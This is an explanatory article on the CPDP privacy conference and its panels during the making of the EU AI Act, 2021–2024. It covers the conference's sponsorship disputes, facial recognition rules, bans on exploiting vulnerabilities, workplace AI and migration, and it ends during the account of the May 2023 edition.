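# CPDP and the EU AI Act debates, 2021–2024

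## The conference, the law and the January 2021 edition

Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) is a yearly conference in Brussels where officials, regulators, academics, companies and campaigners discuss data protection and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The AI Act is the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Four editions of the conference span the making of the law, from January 2021, before a draft existed, to May 2024, the day after the final vote. Commission officials and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sat on panels with people who wanted to shape the text, so the programmes are a fair guide to what was in dispute at each stage, but they reveal little about who persuaded whom.

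### How the conference works

Research groups from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the Université de Namur and Tilburg University founded the conference in 2007. Inria, the French institute for computer science, and a German Fraunhofer institute joined in the following years, and 20 academic centres now back CPDP. The organisers added "ai" to the name in 2024. Paul De Hert, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is the conference's founder and director. A programming committee chooses the sessions, a scientific committee of academics oversees that choice, and a Belgian non-profit, Privacy Salon, runs the finances.

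Outside organisations propose most CPDP sessions. For the January 2021 edition, CPDP invited universities, research projects and think tanks to propose panels by 30 June 2020. An organisation whose panel the committee accepted paid €1,300 and covered its speakers' travel and lodging, though non-profits that could not afford the fee could ask about it. The call listed sixteen preferred topics, including the surveillance of migration and "algorithmic harms and data justice", but none mentioned artificial intelligence by name. The edition's many AI panels were largely the choice of the outside organisations that proposed them.

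Those bodies included NGOs, companies and EU institutions as well as universities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, both organised panels in 2021. A session usually has a moderator and about four speakers. CPDP's *Panel Submission Form* for 2026 limits each panel to two people from the organising institution and requires at least three countries to be represented.

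The organisers printed stars beside many of the 2021 panels, usually six per panel, divided among the labels "academic", "business" and "policy". The stars do not correspond to the type of organiser. For example, a panel by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, got three for policy, two for business and one for academic.

In his foreword to the 2021 programme, De Hert counted 542 speakers and 85 panels. Writing in EUobserver, the managing director, Bianca-Ioana Marcu, announced more than 80 panels for May 2022 and named the AI Act as one of the key topics. Neither count includes the audience. The conference has since grown to about 150 panels in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Europe’s digital crossroads* (2026), though that total probably includes workshops. The international digital rights organisation Access Now (2021) called CPDP "one of the must-attend events for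 people working in privacy".

Activists also have their own event, Privacy Camp, alongside the conference. In 2021 it took place online on 26 January, the day before the main conference, and mixed panels with workshops. EDRi organised it with a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, a Brussels institute for European studies and Privacy Salon, so the campaigners' meeting and the conference share some organisers. That evening the Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre, held CPDP's opening event on digital sovereignty, with Microsoft as a co-organiser.

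### Who pays for it

CPDP is funded by fees from panel organisers and participants, sponsorship, and grants. Its published funding policy allows no sponsor to cover more than 7.5% of the conference's total cost, and private companies together to cover no more than 49%. The largest sponsorship package in that version of the policy cost €30,000, which fits under the 7.5% cap only if the conference costs at least €400,000. CPDP later raised the top package to €36,000 without changing either cap. The organisers also reserve the right to refuse sponsors whose main business conflicts with the conference's aims or whose presence would keep others away.

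The policy also rules out giving a sponsor "any influence over the entire programme", but this wording does not rule out influence over part of it. Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Mozilla, Uber and Workday sponsored the 2021 edition, and each organised at least one panel that included a member of its own staff. Outsiders sat on these panels too. Apple's session on advertising listed its chief executive, Tim Cook, as introductory speaker and New Zealand's privacy commissioner as moderator.

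This arrangement has long had critics. In *Why I'm not speaking at CPDP*, the designer and activist Aral Balkan explained that he had withdrawn from a plenary panel on surveillance capitalism after finding Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and then Google, Facebook and Microsoft among the sponsors. The technology news site Motherboard also listed Palantir as a sponsor of the 2016 edition. Balkan objected to the conference's content, pointing to sessions chaired by Microsoft and Facebook employees and to one that presented work Facebook had commissioned. He also argued that even if sponsors had no influence on the programme, a privacy conference under their logos would lend them legitimacy on privacy. He was happy to debate Palantir, Google and Facebook on a panel, as long as they had not "paid for the table".

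The dispute extended beyond CPDP. A statement that Niels ten Oever (2018) posted to a mailing list criticised the Amsterdam Privacy Conference for keeping Palantir as a sponsor, and noted that some other events had dropped the company. The sponsor pages of CPDP's 2021 programme do not list Palantir, but a Palantir employee was due to speak on a University of Haifa panel about auditing AI systems. This is roughly the arrangement Balkan had asked for with Palantir, though not with the other three companies.

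De Hert answered a later round of criticism in a CPDP statement (2025). He wrote that CPDP is neither a trade fair nor an activist forum, and that scrutiny of its sponsors is legitimate. He said that the organisers had ended some sponsorships after reference groups raised concerns, and had replaced sponsor-organised panels with a pool of industry experts from which other organisers could pick speakers. When some organisers feared for the conference's independence, CPDP made clear that the pool was optional. Yet CPDP's 2026 sponsorship offer still includes the right to organise a panel for €30,000, or one on the main stage for €40,000. The 2027 call is addressed to research, public and civil-society bodies, and CPDP directs for-profit organisations elsewhere.

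Caps and disclosure are a reasonable answer to the worry about content, because a reader of the programme can see which company organised which session, but they do nothing about legitimacy. In the AI Act debates, this meant that companies the law would regulate organised some of the panels on how to regulate AI.

### The proposal and its path

The Commission's proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and sought to ban a short list of the riskiest. The list covered systems that harm people through subliminal manipulation or by exploiting their age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities. It also covered police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people live and from a distance by bodily features such as the face. The proposal would still let police use it to search for victims of crime and missing children, to prevent imminent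 threats such as a terrorist attack, and to pursue people suspected of serious offences.

High-risk AI systems took up most of the text. These are systems that the law allows under conditions. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices or lifts. Others appear on a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
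- employment
- access to essential services such as credit and public benefits
- policing
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Most duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market. It must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and security. For most uses on the list, the provider would check its own compliance. If it followed a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written for the purpose), authorities would presume it met the matching legal requirement. The proposal gave much lighter duties to the deployer, which uses the system in its own work.

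For a third group of uses, the Commission asked only that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, when a system is reading their emotions, and when a picture or video is a deepfake. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, counted as minimal risk and carried no new obligations. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as large language models; those rules were added later.

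The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must both agree to a proposal of this kind. Each first settles its own position. In Parliament, a member known as the rapporteur drafts that position and negotiates for it. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, because two committees shared responsibility for it. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then agree on one text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. The table lists these steps alongside the four conferences.

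| Date | Step in the law | CPDP edition |
|---|---|---|
| 27–29 January 2021 | | Online |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | |
| 20 April 2022 | Rapporteurs publish their draft report | |
| 23–25 May 2022 | | Brussels |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | |
| 11 May 2023 | Parliament's two lead committees vote | |
| 24–26 May 2023 | | Brussels |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's full assembly votes its position | |
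| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal | |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text | |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves the final text | |
| 22–24 May 2024 | | Brussels |
| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force | |

The online edition of 2021 therefore came about three months before there was anything to amend. Its speakers could argue about whether Europe needed a law on AI and what such a law should contain, but not about articles. The first main edition with the text on the table was that of May 2022. (The organisers had also planned a Latin American conference for July 2021.)

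### January 2021: a debate without a text

The 2021 programme scheduled Didier Reynders, the EU commissioner for justice, to introduce a panel on the EU's digital strategy, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, to close the conference with De Hert. It doesn't contain either speech. It shows only whom the organisers planned to have speak and which questions they set, so a recording, a speech text or a report of the session is needed to establish what anyone said.

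De Hert's foreword is about the limits of his own field, data protection. He wrote that data protection is strongest when it turns a dispute for or against a technology into a discussion of how to design and use it. His example was the airport body scanner of the late 2000s, where data protection rules made the difference between badly designed scanners and transparent, lawful ones. But he thought this approach did not suit every technology, and that debates about high-risk ones "can end with a 'no go' or a 'ban'". He saw the American tendency to ban facial recognition, at least in certain places or for a time, as a warning to Europeans who thought data protection was enough. The Commission's draft later proposed conditions for most risky uses and a ban on a few.

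On the first morning, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions, took up the same doubt by asking whether data protection can help safeguard other fundamental rights and whether data protection impact assessments work for rights beyond data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires these written assessments before risky processing. The speakers were David Reichel of FRA, Sophie Kwasny of the Council of Europe, Lilian Edwards of Newcastle University and Pagona Tsormpatzoudi of Mastercard, and Frederike Kaltheuner of the European AI Fund moderated.

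There is a case for answering yes. The GDPR speaks of risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, so an assessment can in principle cover discrimination or free expression. The trouble is whom it binds. The GDPR puts its duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, often the hospital or employer that bought the system, and says little to the company that built it. The final AI Act left the GDPR in place and put most of its own duties on the provider. It also gave some deployers a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, a subject that came to a head at the May 2023 edition. (The January 2021 programme already had a panel on algorithmic impact assessment.)

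The panel "AI Regulation in Europe & Fundamental Rights" was to discuss whether the efforts of the Council of Europe, the Commission's expert group, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO to write AI principles fitted together, and whether global rules for high-risk AI were possible while states were competing with each other. Merve Hickok of AI Ethicist, the organiser, moderated. The speakers were Peggy Valcke from the Council of Europe's committee on AI, Friederike Reinhold of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, the law scholar Oreste Pollicino and the MEP Alexandra Geese. Hickok's text placed the biggest risks in health, education, security, defence and public services. Under the final law, many uses in education and public services are high-risk, as is much medical AI, through the rules for medical devices. The law does not cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

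The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, held a panel on what a global legal framework for AI would have to contain and what plans for one existed. Marc Rotenberg moderated, and the speakers were Tuan Nguyen of the Michael Dukakis Institute, Malavika Jayaram of Digital Asia Hub, the German data protection commissioner Marit Hansen and the MEP Eva Kaili. Rotenberg, Jayaram and Hansen also sat on CPDP's own committees. The organisers expected the Council of Europe to propose a treaty in 2021. It adopted one in May 2024, separately from the AI Act.

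In its panel at the January 2021 conference, "How can regulation help build trustworthy artificial intelligence?", Workday took it as given that the Commission would publish draft legislation "this spring". Audrey Plonk of the OECD moderated a discussion between Barbara Cosgrove of Workday, Daniel Braun of the Commission, Francesca Fellowes of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs and Raphaël Gellert of Radboud University. They had to consider how to divide responsibility among companies, authorities and regulators, and what standards organisations could contribute. Workday had a direct interest in both questions, since it sells software to personnel departments and the Commission would later put AI for hiring on its high-risk list. The final law kept AI for hiring on that list and preserved the draft's large role for harmonised standards.

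De Hert's choice between conditions and a ban also came up in particular cases elsewhere in the programme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, asked whether software that watches students through their webcams during exams could ever be made fair, or was incompatible with their rights. The legislators chose conditions, classifying systems that detect cheating in tests as high-risk. A panel on automated gender attribution, with Daniel Leufer of Access Now and the MEP Karen Melchior among the speakers, asked what lawmakers should do about systems that sort people into male and female. The final law answers that question less clearly. It bans the use of biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation, but does not list gender.

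The plainest contrast between panels on the same subject was between two on policing, both held on the first day. At Tilburg University's session on AI in state surveillance, Christian Wiese Svanberg of the Danish police and Zoe Kardasiadou of the Commission were to look for safeguards with Lotte Houwing of the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom and two academics. EDRi's session, "New Police Surveillance Technologies", included no police officers or officials. Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi moderated, and the speakers were Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Alyna Smith of the migrants' rights network PICUM, Chris Jones of Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, and Petra Molnar of York University in Toronto.

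EDRi and its members were already campaigning against facial recognition, which EDRi called "only the tip of the surveillance iceberg". The organisers saw the rest as crime prediction, migration control and ever larger police databases, with the heaviest effects on communities that the police already watched most closely. They asked how activists could work on these together instead of one technology at a time. The final AI Act regulates these technologies separately. It bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, treats many other police and border systems as high-risk, and has specific rules for facial recognition.

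## May 2022: the draft law in Parliament and facial recognition

CPDP's May 2022 edition had 92 panel sessions, more than 450 speakers and over 1,400 attendees, according to *CPDP2022* by Anwana, Rak and colleagues (2022), who organised one of the panels. Parliament's rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, had published their draft report a month earlier, and other members were amending it. They eventually tabled more than 3,300 amendments, a few hundred more than for the GDPR, as Bracy reported in *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*. Tudorache's own committee amendments are dated 13 June in the Parltrack database, so Parliament's text was still open when the conference met.

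### The rapporteurs' draft report

Benifei and Tudorache's *Draft Report* (2022) kept the Commission's sorting of AI by risk and covered only "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree". The two men came from different political groups, the Social Democrats and the liberal Renew, so a change's absence from the draft does not show that either of them opposed it.

The rapporteurs added several uses to the high-risk list, including systems that sort patients by urgency, decide who can get health or life insurance, or help parties influence voters. All three are on the final list in some form. The rapporteurs also wanted high-risk status for deepfakes of real people and for news articles written by AI, but the final law imposes only labelling duties for these. Under their proposals, public authorities would have to register the high-risk systems they use, and people would have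 to be told when such a system helps to decide about them. The rapporteurs also eased a requirement for companies. The Commission had asked for training data "free of errors", and they made this a goal to pursue as far as possible, roughly as the final law does.

The rapporteurs added only one new ban, on predictive policing of individuals. The Commission had classified software that estimates whether a person will offend or reoffend as high-risk, and the rapporteurs moved it to the prohibited list. They argued that such predictions violate human dignity and the presumption of innocence and carry a particular risk of discrimination. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS had asked for the same change a year earlier. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they objected to a computer classifying people by their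 future behaviour "independent of one's own free will".

Campaigners welcomed the ban but thought it too narrow. In *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, EDRi complained that the draft left out "place-based" systems, which forecast where crime will happen instead of who will commit it. Critics usually worry that these systems send officers back to neighbourhoods the police already watch closely, where new arrests then seem to confirm the forecast. EDRi also criticised the lack of bans on remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and some uses of AI in asylum cases.

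The final ban is narrower than the rapporteurs' version. It applies only to predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality traits, and it no longer mentions past offences. Both versions forbid software that gives a man a high burglary score because of his age, address and debts. But the final law expressly permits a detective who already has the man's fingerprints from a break-in to use software to help assess his involvement, an exception the draft did not include. Neither version bans place-based forecasting.

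### Who counts as vulnerable

On the opening night, 22 May, a panel discussed the ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The rapporteurs had left this ban exactly as the Commission wrote it. Gianclaudio Malgieri of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel moderated. The speakers were Benifei, Louisa Klingvall of the Commission, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, Ivana Bartoletti of the University of Oxford and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. The think tank's *FPF at CPDP 2022* (2022), written after the event, confirms the line-up and the question of whether the law's definition of vulnerability could be broader, but does not give the speakers' answers.

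In its announcement, CPDP (2022) called the ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities "very limited". The Commission's proposal covered vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and the Council's working text had already added social and economic conditions. The organisers understood vulnerability more broadly, as something that can arise from any strong imbalance between two parties, such as an employer and an employee or a hospital and a patient. They found this idea in Article 7 of the proposal, which listed imbalances of power and knowledge among the factors the Commission should weigh before adding a use to the high-risk list.

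A hypothetical lender illustrates the difference between the versions. Its system picks out people who have fallen behind on their rent and shows them advertisements for a ruinously expensive loan at the end of the month, when they are most likely to accept.

The ban in the Commission's proposal did not cover the lender, because it applied to vulnerabilities due to age or disability, not debt. It also required that the system cause, or be likely to cause, "physical or psychological harm", whereas these borrowers mostly lose money. The EDPB and EDPS had named this harm requirement among several conditions that could make the bans "meaningless in practice". The Council's position of December 2022 extended the ban to vulnerabilities due to "a specific social or economic situation", which includes debt, but kept the harm requirement.

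Article 5(1)(b) of the final law removes both. It protects people who are vulnerable "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Prohibited AI practices*, and it covers "significant harm", which can be financial. The lender does not have to intend the result, since it is enough that the system has the *effect* of materially distorting what people do. A regulator would still have to show that the distortion was material, that the harm was significant, and that falling behind on rent is a "specific" situation. The last point is arguable, because the examples in the law's preamble are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities.

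The final ban is considerably wider than the one Benifei's panel discussed, but it does not adopt the organisers' broader idea. An adult on an ordinary wage whose employer's software pressures her into extra shifts is in a weak position but is not necessarily vulnerable in the sense of Article 5. Imbalance of power stayed in Article 7 as a factor in deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, and it is not a ground for a ban. Other law may cover part of the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already restrict much manipulation that relies on personal data or happens on platforms.

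### Workers, patients and platforms

A panel on the first day discussed how far the draft protected employees from AI that monitors them or makes decisions about them. Zanfir-Fortuna moderated. The speakers were Aida Ponce del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute, Diego Naranjo of EDRi, Paul Nemitz of the Commission's justice department and Simon Hania, Uber's data protection officer. Uber had a stake because its software allocates work to drivers, and the proposal already listed task allocation as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum described the debate as lively but covered the arguments only in a short online thread, so its account does not show who defended the draft and who attacked it.

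The final law gives workers a mixture of bans and notice requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, considers the ban on inferring traits such as trade union membership from biometric data the strongest protection (CDT, 2025). The law also forbids emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban has a large gap because it applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It does not cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of her emails. The EDPB and EDPS had wanted emotion recognition banned nearly everywhere, with exceptions for uses such as health and research.

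Most workplace AI remains lawful as a high-risk use. This covers systems that screen applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on behaviour, or monitor performance. Before using one, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The AI Act gives workers no right to negotiate over a system or refuse it, but it lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better. Trade unions evidently still considered the matter open. At a later edition of CPDP, Ponce del Castillo moderated *Beyond algorithmic management*, which asked whether the AI Act's requirements on human oversight are adequate for employment.

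The health panel, organised by the University of Vienna, dealt more with overlaps between laws than with gaps in them. Its speakers included Martin Urban of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, a lawyer in private practice and three researchers from Vienna. Anwana and colleagues report that the speakers discussed consent in drug research, the difficulty of making health data anonymous, and medical and consumer devices meant for mental health. The speakers also asked whether the AI Act and the planned European Health Data Space, a law on sharing health records, would together give researchers clear rules. The final AI Act is fairly clear on research, because it exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research and development. Mental health apps are harder to classify. An app that counts as a medical device and needs an outside safety check is high-risk, while one sold for general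 wellbeing usually is not.

On 24 May a panel discussed how social media platforms use AI to find and remove illegal or harmful posts. Access Now's preview of the conference (2022) listed speakers from Meta, the technology industry association ITI and Access Now itself. Eva Maydell, a member of Parliament who worked on AI, also spoke, though the preview did not list her. According to Privacy Laws & Business's *EU AI Act makes progress*, she wanted lawmakers to concentrate on the content itself instead of regulating the whole sector at once, and she wanted the AI Act to be consistent with the Digital Services Act. The legislators roughly divided the work that way. Content moderation is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and report on automated moderation.

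No record turned up of Tudorache speaking at any CPDP edition. This is weak evidence that he never did, since he may have joined a session without being named in its announcement, as Maydell did. He discussed the law elsewhere, including in an interview with Bracy for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The account of the opening night confirms that Benifei took part.

### Facial recognition

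Facial recognition in public places divided Parliament and the Council more than any other part of the list of bans. The Commission's ban covered only live identification by the police, with exceptions for victims, imminent threats and suspects. A suspect's offence had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years and fall into one of the 32 categories in the EU's law on arrest warrants. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, beforehand unless the case was urgent. The draft classed identification from recordings and live identification by anyone other than the police as high-risk, but allowed both within the limits of data protection law.

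EDRi and its allies were campaigning for much more under the name Reclaim Your Face. From February 2021 they collected signatures for a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign it. They fell well short of a million, but their demand had support inside the institutions. Benifei backed a ban at a debate outside CPDP, which EU Reporter covered in *Resistance to biometric mass surveillance is growing*. At an online workshop in June 2022, Ella Jakubowska of EDRi argued that the ban should cover both live and later identification and have no exceptions. She said that deleting the data quickly would not remove the danger of mass surveillance. Biometric Update's *Biometrics community breaks down details of AI Act proposals in EAB workshop* (2022) also reports that Xabier Lareo of the EDPS supported EDRi's position on the ban.

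The most detailed case against the Commission's approach is in the joint opinion of June 2021. The EDPB and EDPS called for a ban on any automated recognition of people in public, by anyone, whether from the face, gait, voice or even the way they type. They gave three reasons for thinking the exceptions flawed:

- The line between live and later identification is in the wrong place. If the police identify everyone at a protest from a video the next day, people have as much reason to stay at home as if the cameras had recognised them on the spot.
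- The purpose does not settle how intrusive a system is. A private security firm scanning a square threatens the people in it just as the police would.
- There will almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the system continuously, so an exception for suspects could swallow the ban.

Supporters of keeping some police use also had a serious argument. Days after the proposal came out, a research chair in Grenoble organised a workshop with Microsoft at which both camps gave their views. Its report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, describes one camp's view that the technology has "a lot to offer as a tool for enhancing public security" if strict limits and safeguards are in place. The proposal's exceptions follow that reasoning. When a child has been abducted, a few hours can decide whether she lives, and officers watching dozens of screens may miss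 a face that software would catch. The police would be looking for one person, with a judge's approval, within a limited time and area.

The weak point is that a judge can limit only whom the police look for. To find one child in a railway station, the system still has to measure every passenger's face. Supporters of the exceptions can accept this and still think the scanning is justified in rare cases. Whether those cases would stay rare depends on how police forces behave, which legal drafting can only partly control.

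Facial recognition had its own session on the first morning of CPDP 2022. Access Now's preview announced its own Daniel Leufer, James Dipple-Johnstone of the British data protection authority and Anna Colaps of the EDPS as speakers, with Michael Maguire of the Canadian privacy commissioner's office as moderator. They were to compare national strategies and recent investigations, including those into Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from photographs collected online. No listed speaker represented a police force or a company selling the technology. The University of Groningen's *Governance and Regulation of AI from the Perspective of Autonomy and Privacy* (2022) describes a panel that asked whether police should be allowed to test live facial recognition "in real settings".

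The final law addresses parts of both discussions. It bans building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is Clearview's method. It allows supervised tests of high-risk systems in real conditions but does not exempt these tests from the ban on live police identification.

In November 2022 Benifei told an IAPP conference that Parliament would strengthen the ban while the Council was "going in the opposite direction", Bracy reported. The Council's position, agreed the following month, added threats to critical infrastructure to the exceptions and dropped the requirement that a threat be imminent. In May 2023 Parliament's two committees voted to ban live identification without exceptions. The full Parliament kept that ban in June, after rejecting a centre-right attempt to restore some exceptions.

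| Position | Live identification in public places | Identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Ban for police, with exceptions | High-risk |
| EDPB and EDPS, June 2021 | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |
| Council, December 2022 | Ban for police, with wider exceptions | High-risk |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Ban for everyone | Ban, except for a serious crime already committed and with a judge's approval |
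| Final law, 2024 | Ban for police, with exceptions that each country can adopt or refuse | High-risk, with approval required for many police searches |

The final law on live identification is much closer to the Commission's position than to Parliament's. It restores the three exceptions in somewhat tighter form. A suspect's offence must now be one of 16 listed crimes, such as terrorism, murder or rape, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. These conditions make permanent scanning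 harder to justify, which partly meets the authorities' third objection, but they do not protect the passengers in the station.

Parliament got more of what it wanted on recorded footage, though far from all of it. Police may not run untargeted searches of footage with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They need approval within 48 hours when they look for a particular suspect or convicted person, but not when they first identify a possible suspect. If a camera films someone smashing a shop window during a demonstration, officers can run that face through a database to get a name without asking a judge. Doing the same to the peaceful marchers nearby would be unlawful. This ban covers much of the authorities' example of the protest, but it depends on someone checking what the police searched for.

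The authorities' second objection had the least effect. The ban does not cover shops or stadiums that identify visitors in real time, but they must meet the high-risk requirements and the GDPR's strict conditions for using biometric data.

The exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public places apply only in member states that pass a law permitting them. Each state can permit all, some or none of the exceptions. In a country without such a law, police may not use the technology in public places even to look for a missing child.

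## May 2023: migration, impact assessments and general-purpose AI

CPDP's May 2023 edition took place between the European Parliament's committee vote and full vote on the AI Act, when members had settled most of the text but could still change it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and the Commission's two-year-old draft had no rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The organisers' foreword mentioned "the latest calls from experts around the world to press pause" on AI.

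In CPDP's programme, *Ideas That Drive Our Digital World*, only two session titles name the AI Act, those of EDRi's panel on migration and a panel on technical standards. The descriptions of more than a dozen other sessions mention it. One page is still marked "preliminary version" and a Mozilla session has neither title nor speakers, so some line-ups may have changed before the conference opened. The migration panel is better documented, since Access Now (2023) announced the same speakers that week and De Martin (2023) later drew on the discussion in *Exploring the impact of AI Systems on People on the Move*.

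A session organised by Uber dealt with testing AI for bias. Its speakers included an Uber data scientist, Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the AI Act, and an official of the British data protection authority. To find out whether a system rejects Black applicants more often, for example, a company has to know which applicants are Black, and the GDPR protects that information especially strictly. In a speech that March, the EDPS (2023) had warned that the draft Act could lead developers to collect such data "for each and every system". The Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only when they cannot do so with other data, and they must delete it afterwards.

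### Migration

EDRi's panel, "AI Act for all people?", was on the first morning's programme. Sarah Chander of EDRi moderated, and the speakers were Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, Alyna Smith of PICUM, Anna Moscibroda of the Commission's justice department and Niovi Vavoula of Queen Mary University of London. The line-up heavily favoured one side. EDRi, Access Now and PICUM had helped to draft the demands in Access Now's *Joint statement*, which Vavoula and some 160 organisations signed. Moscibroda was the only official, and no interior ministry or border agency was represented.

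The signatories wanted to ban four uses of AI in migration: forecasts used to stop people from migrating, automated risk profiles of individuals, emotion recognition such as "lie detectors", and remote biometric identification at borders. They also wanted more border systems on the high-risk list, a public register of all AI that authorities use in migration, and an end to the draft's exemption for the EU's migration databases.

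Some of the signatories' demands, such as those on forecasting, were hard to turn into law. If a model predicts that 2,000 people will reach a Greek island next month, an asylum agency can use the number to prepare beds and interpreters, and a coastguard can use it to block the boats. *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* argues against such systems on the grounds that they let authorities direct patrols at people who have not yet set out. The signatories would have banned the coastguard's use and classed the agency's as high-risk. But the software is the same in both cases, so enforcing the ban would have meant proving what an authority did with the forecast.

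In an opinion piece a month before the conference, Chander and Smith (2023) called the lack of protection for migrants "a glaring omission". Smith was more measured in an interview with De Martin. She said it was "already positive" that the first draft recognised many border uses as high-risk, but she objected to gaps in its coverage and safeguards.

The governments based their case on secrecy and speed. The Council's position of December 2022 included several exceptions for police and border authorities, which it justified by the need to keep sensitive operational data confidential. EU law also obliges states to check who crosses the external border, and some people arrive without papers. The secrecy argument is convincing for the indicators that make a system flag a traveller, because smugglers could coach people to avoid them, but it is much weaker for the fact that an authority uses such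 a system.

Member states got most of what they wanted. Parliament had voted in June 2023 to ban emotion recognition in migration control, policing, workplaces and education, but member states had the ban lifted for migration and policing, according to the Maastricht Diplomat. A lie detector at an airport is therefore classed as high-risk rather than banned. The ban on live facial recognition does not apply at border posts either, because the law's preamble does not count them as publicly accessible spaces. Biometric Update's *AI Act leaves asylum seekers unprotected* had reported the same exclusion in the member states' text.

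Besides lie detectors, the final high-risk list covers systems that assess the risk an individual poses, systems that help decide asylum and visa applications, and systems that detect or identify people. Parliament had also wanted the list to include migration forecasting, but it was left out. EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, published after Parliament's final vote, says the list also omits biometric identification and fingerprint scanners. That is an overstatement, since the law exempts only the verification of travel documents.

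Margaritis (2026) also worries that border systems could escape the high-risk rules through an exemption for systems with little effect on decisions. A tool that only sorts incoming files might, but a system that profiles individuals cannot use the exemption. Margaritis is also concerned that the law relaxes human oversight for migration. It does so only by letting border authorities skip the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, if EU or national law considers that rule disproportionate. Someone must still be able to overrule the system.

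Public authorities normally have to register the high-risk systems they use in a public EU database. Police, border and asylum authorities register theirs in a section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. Their entries are also shorter and omit the summary of the impact assessment. EDRi argued that this makes it impossible for affected people, civil society and journalists to know where authorities use AI. That is close to the truth for journalists and researchers, but an authority must tell an asylum seeker if a high-risk system helps to decide her case.

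The EU's large migration databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, which screens visa-free travellers before they leave home. At the 2023 conference the EDPS held a panel on linking these databases, with Vavoula again among the speakers. One question was how to audit the profiling in ETIAS and the EU's visa database for discrimination. The Commission had proposed to leave AI in existing databases outside the AI Act unless later legislation changed them significantly. The final law covers it, but systems in service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply, several years longer than banks' credit-scoring software.

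### Impact assessments

CPDP held a panel on algorithmic impact assessment in January 2021, but the Commission's draft three months later did not require deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. In November 2021 more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, asked the legislators to require every deployer of a high-risk system to assess these effects before using it and publish the result. Their demand addressed a gap, because the company that builds a system for checking benefit claims can test its accuracy but cannot know whether a welfare office will respond to a high score by sending a letter or stopping the payment.

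Three sessions in May 2023 discussed the subject, all with researchers from Utrecht University. Janneke Gerards, Mirko Schäfer and Iris Muis had helped write an assessment method for the Dutch government in 2021. Officials using the method first explain why they want an algorithm, what data and rules the algorithm uses, and what they will do with its output. They then assess which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and whether the interference is justified.

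Gerards was due to speak on EPIC's panel with Gemma Galdon Clavell of the algorithm auditor Eticas, Calli Schroeder of EPIC and the lawyer Charles Albert Helleputte. They were to discuss which parts of an assessment should be public, whether the company or an independent body should carry it out, and how to keep companies from evading it. These aims can conflict, because a company that must publish everything it finds has a reason to investigate less thoroughly.

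The University of Helsinki's panel asked whether assessments should be mandatory. REPAIR's *Beyond Ethics Washing* (2023) lists Schäfer as moderator and Muis, Paul Nemitz of the Commission, Maria Koomen of the Open Governance Network for Europe and David Graus of Randstad as speakers. Randstad is a recruitment company, so mandatory assessments would affect it.

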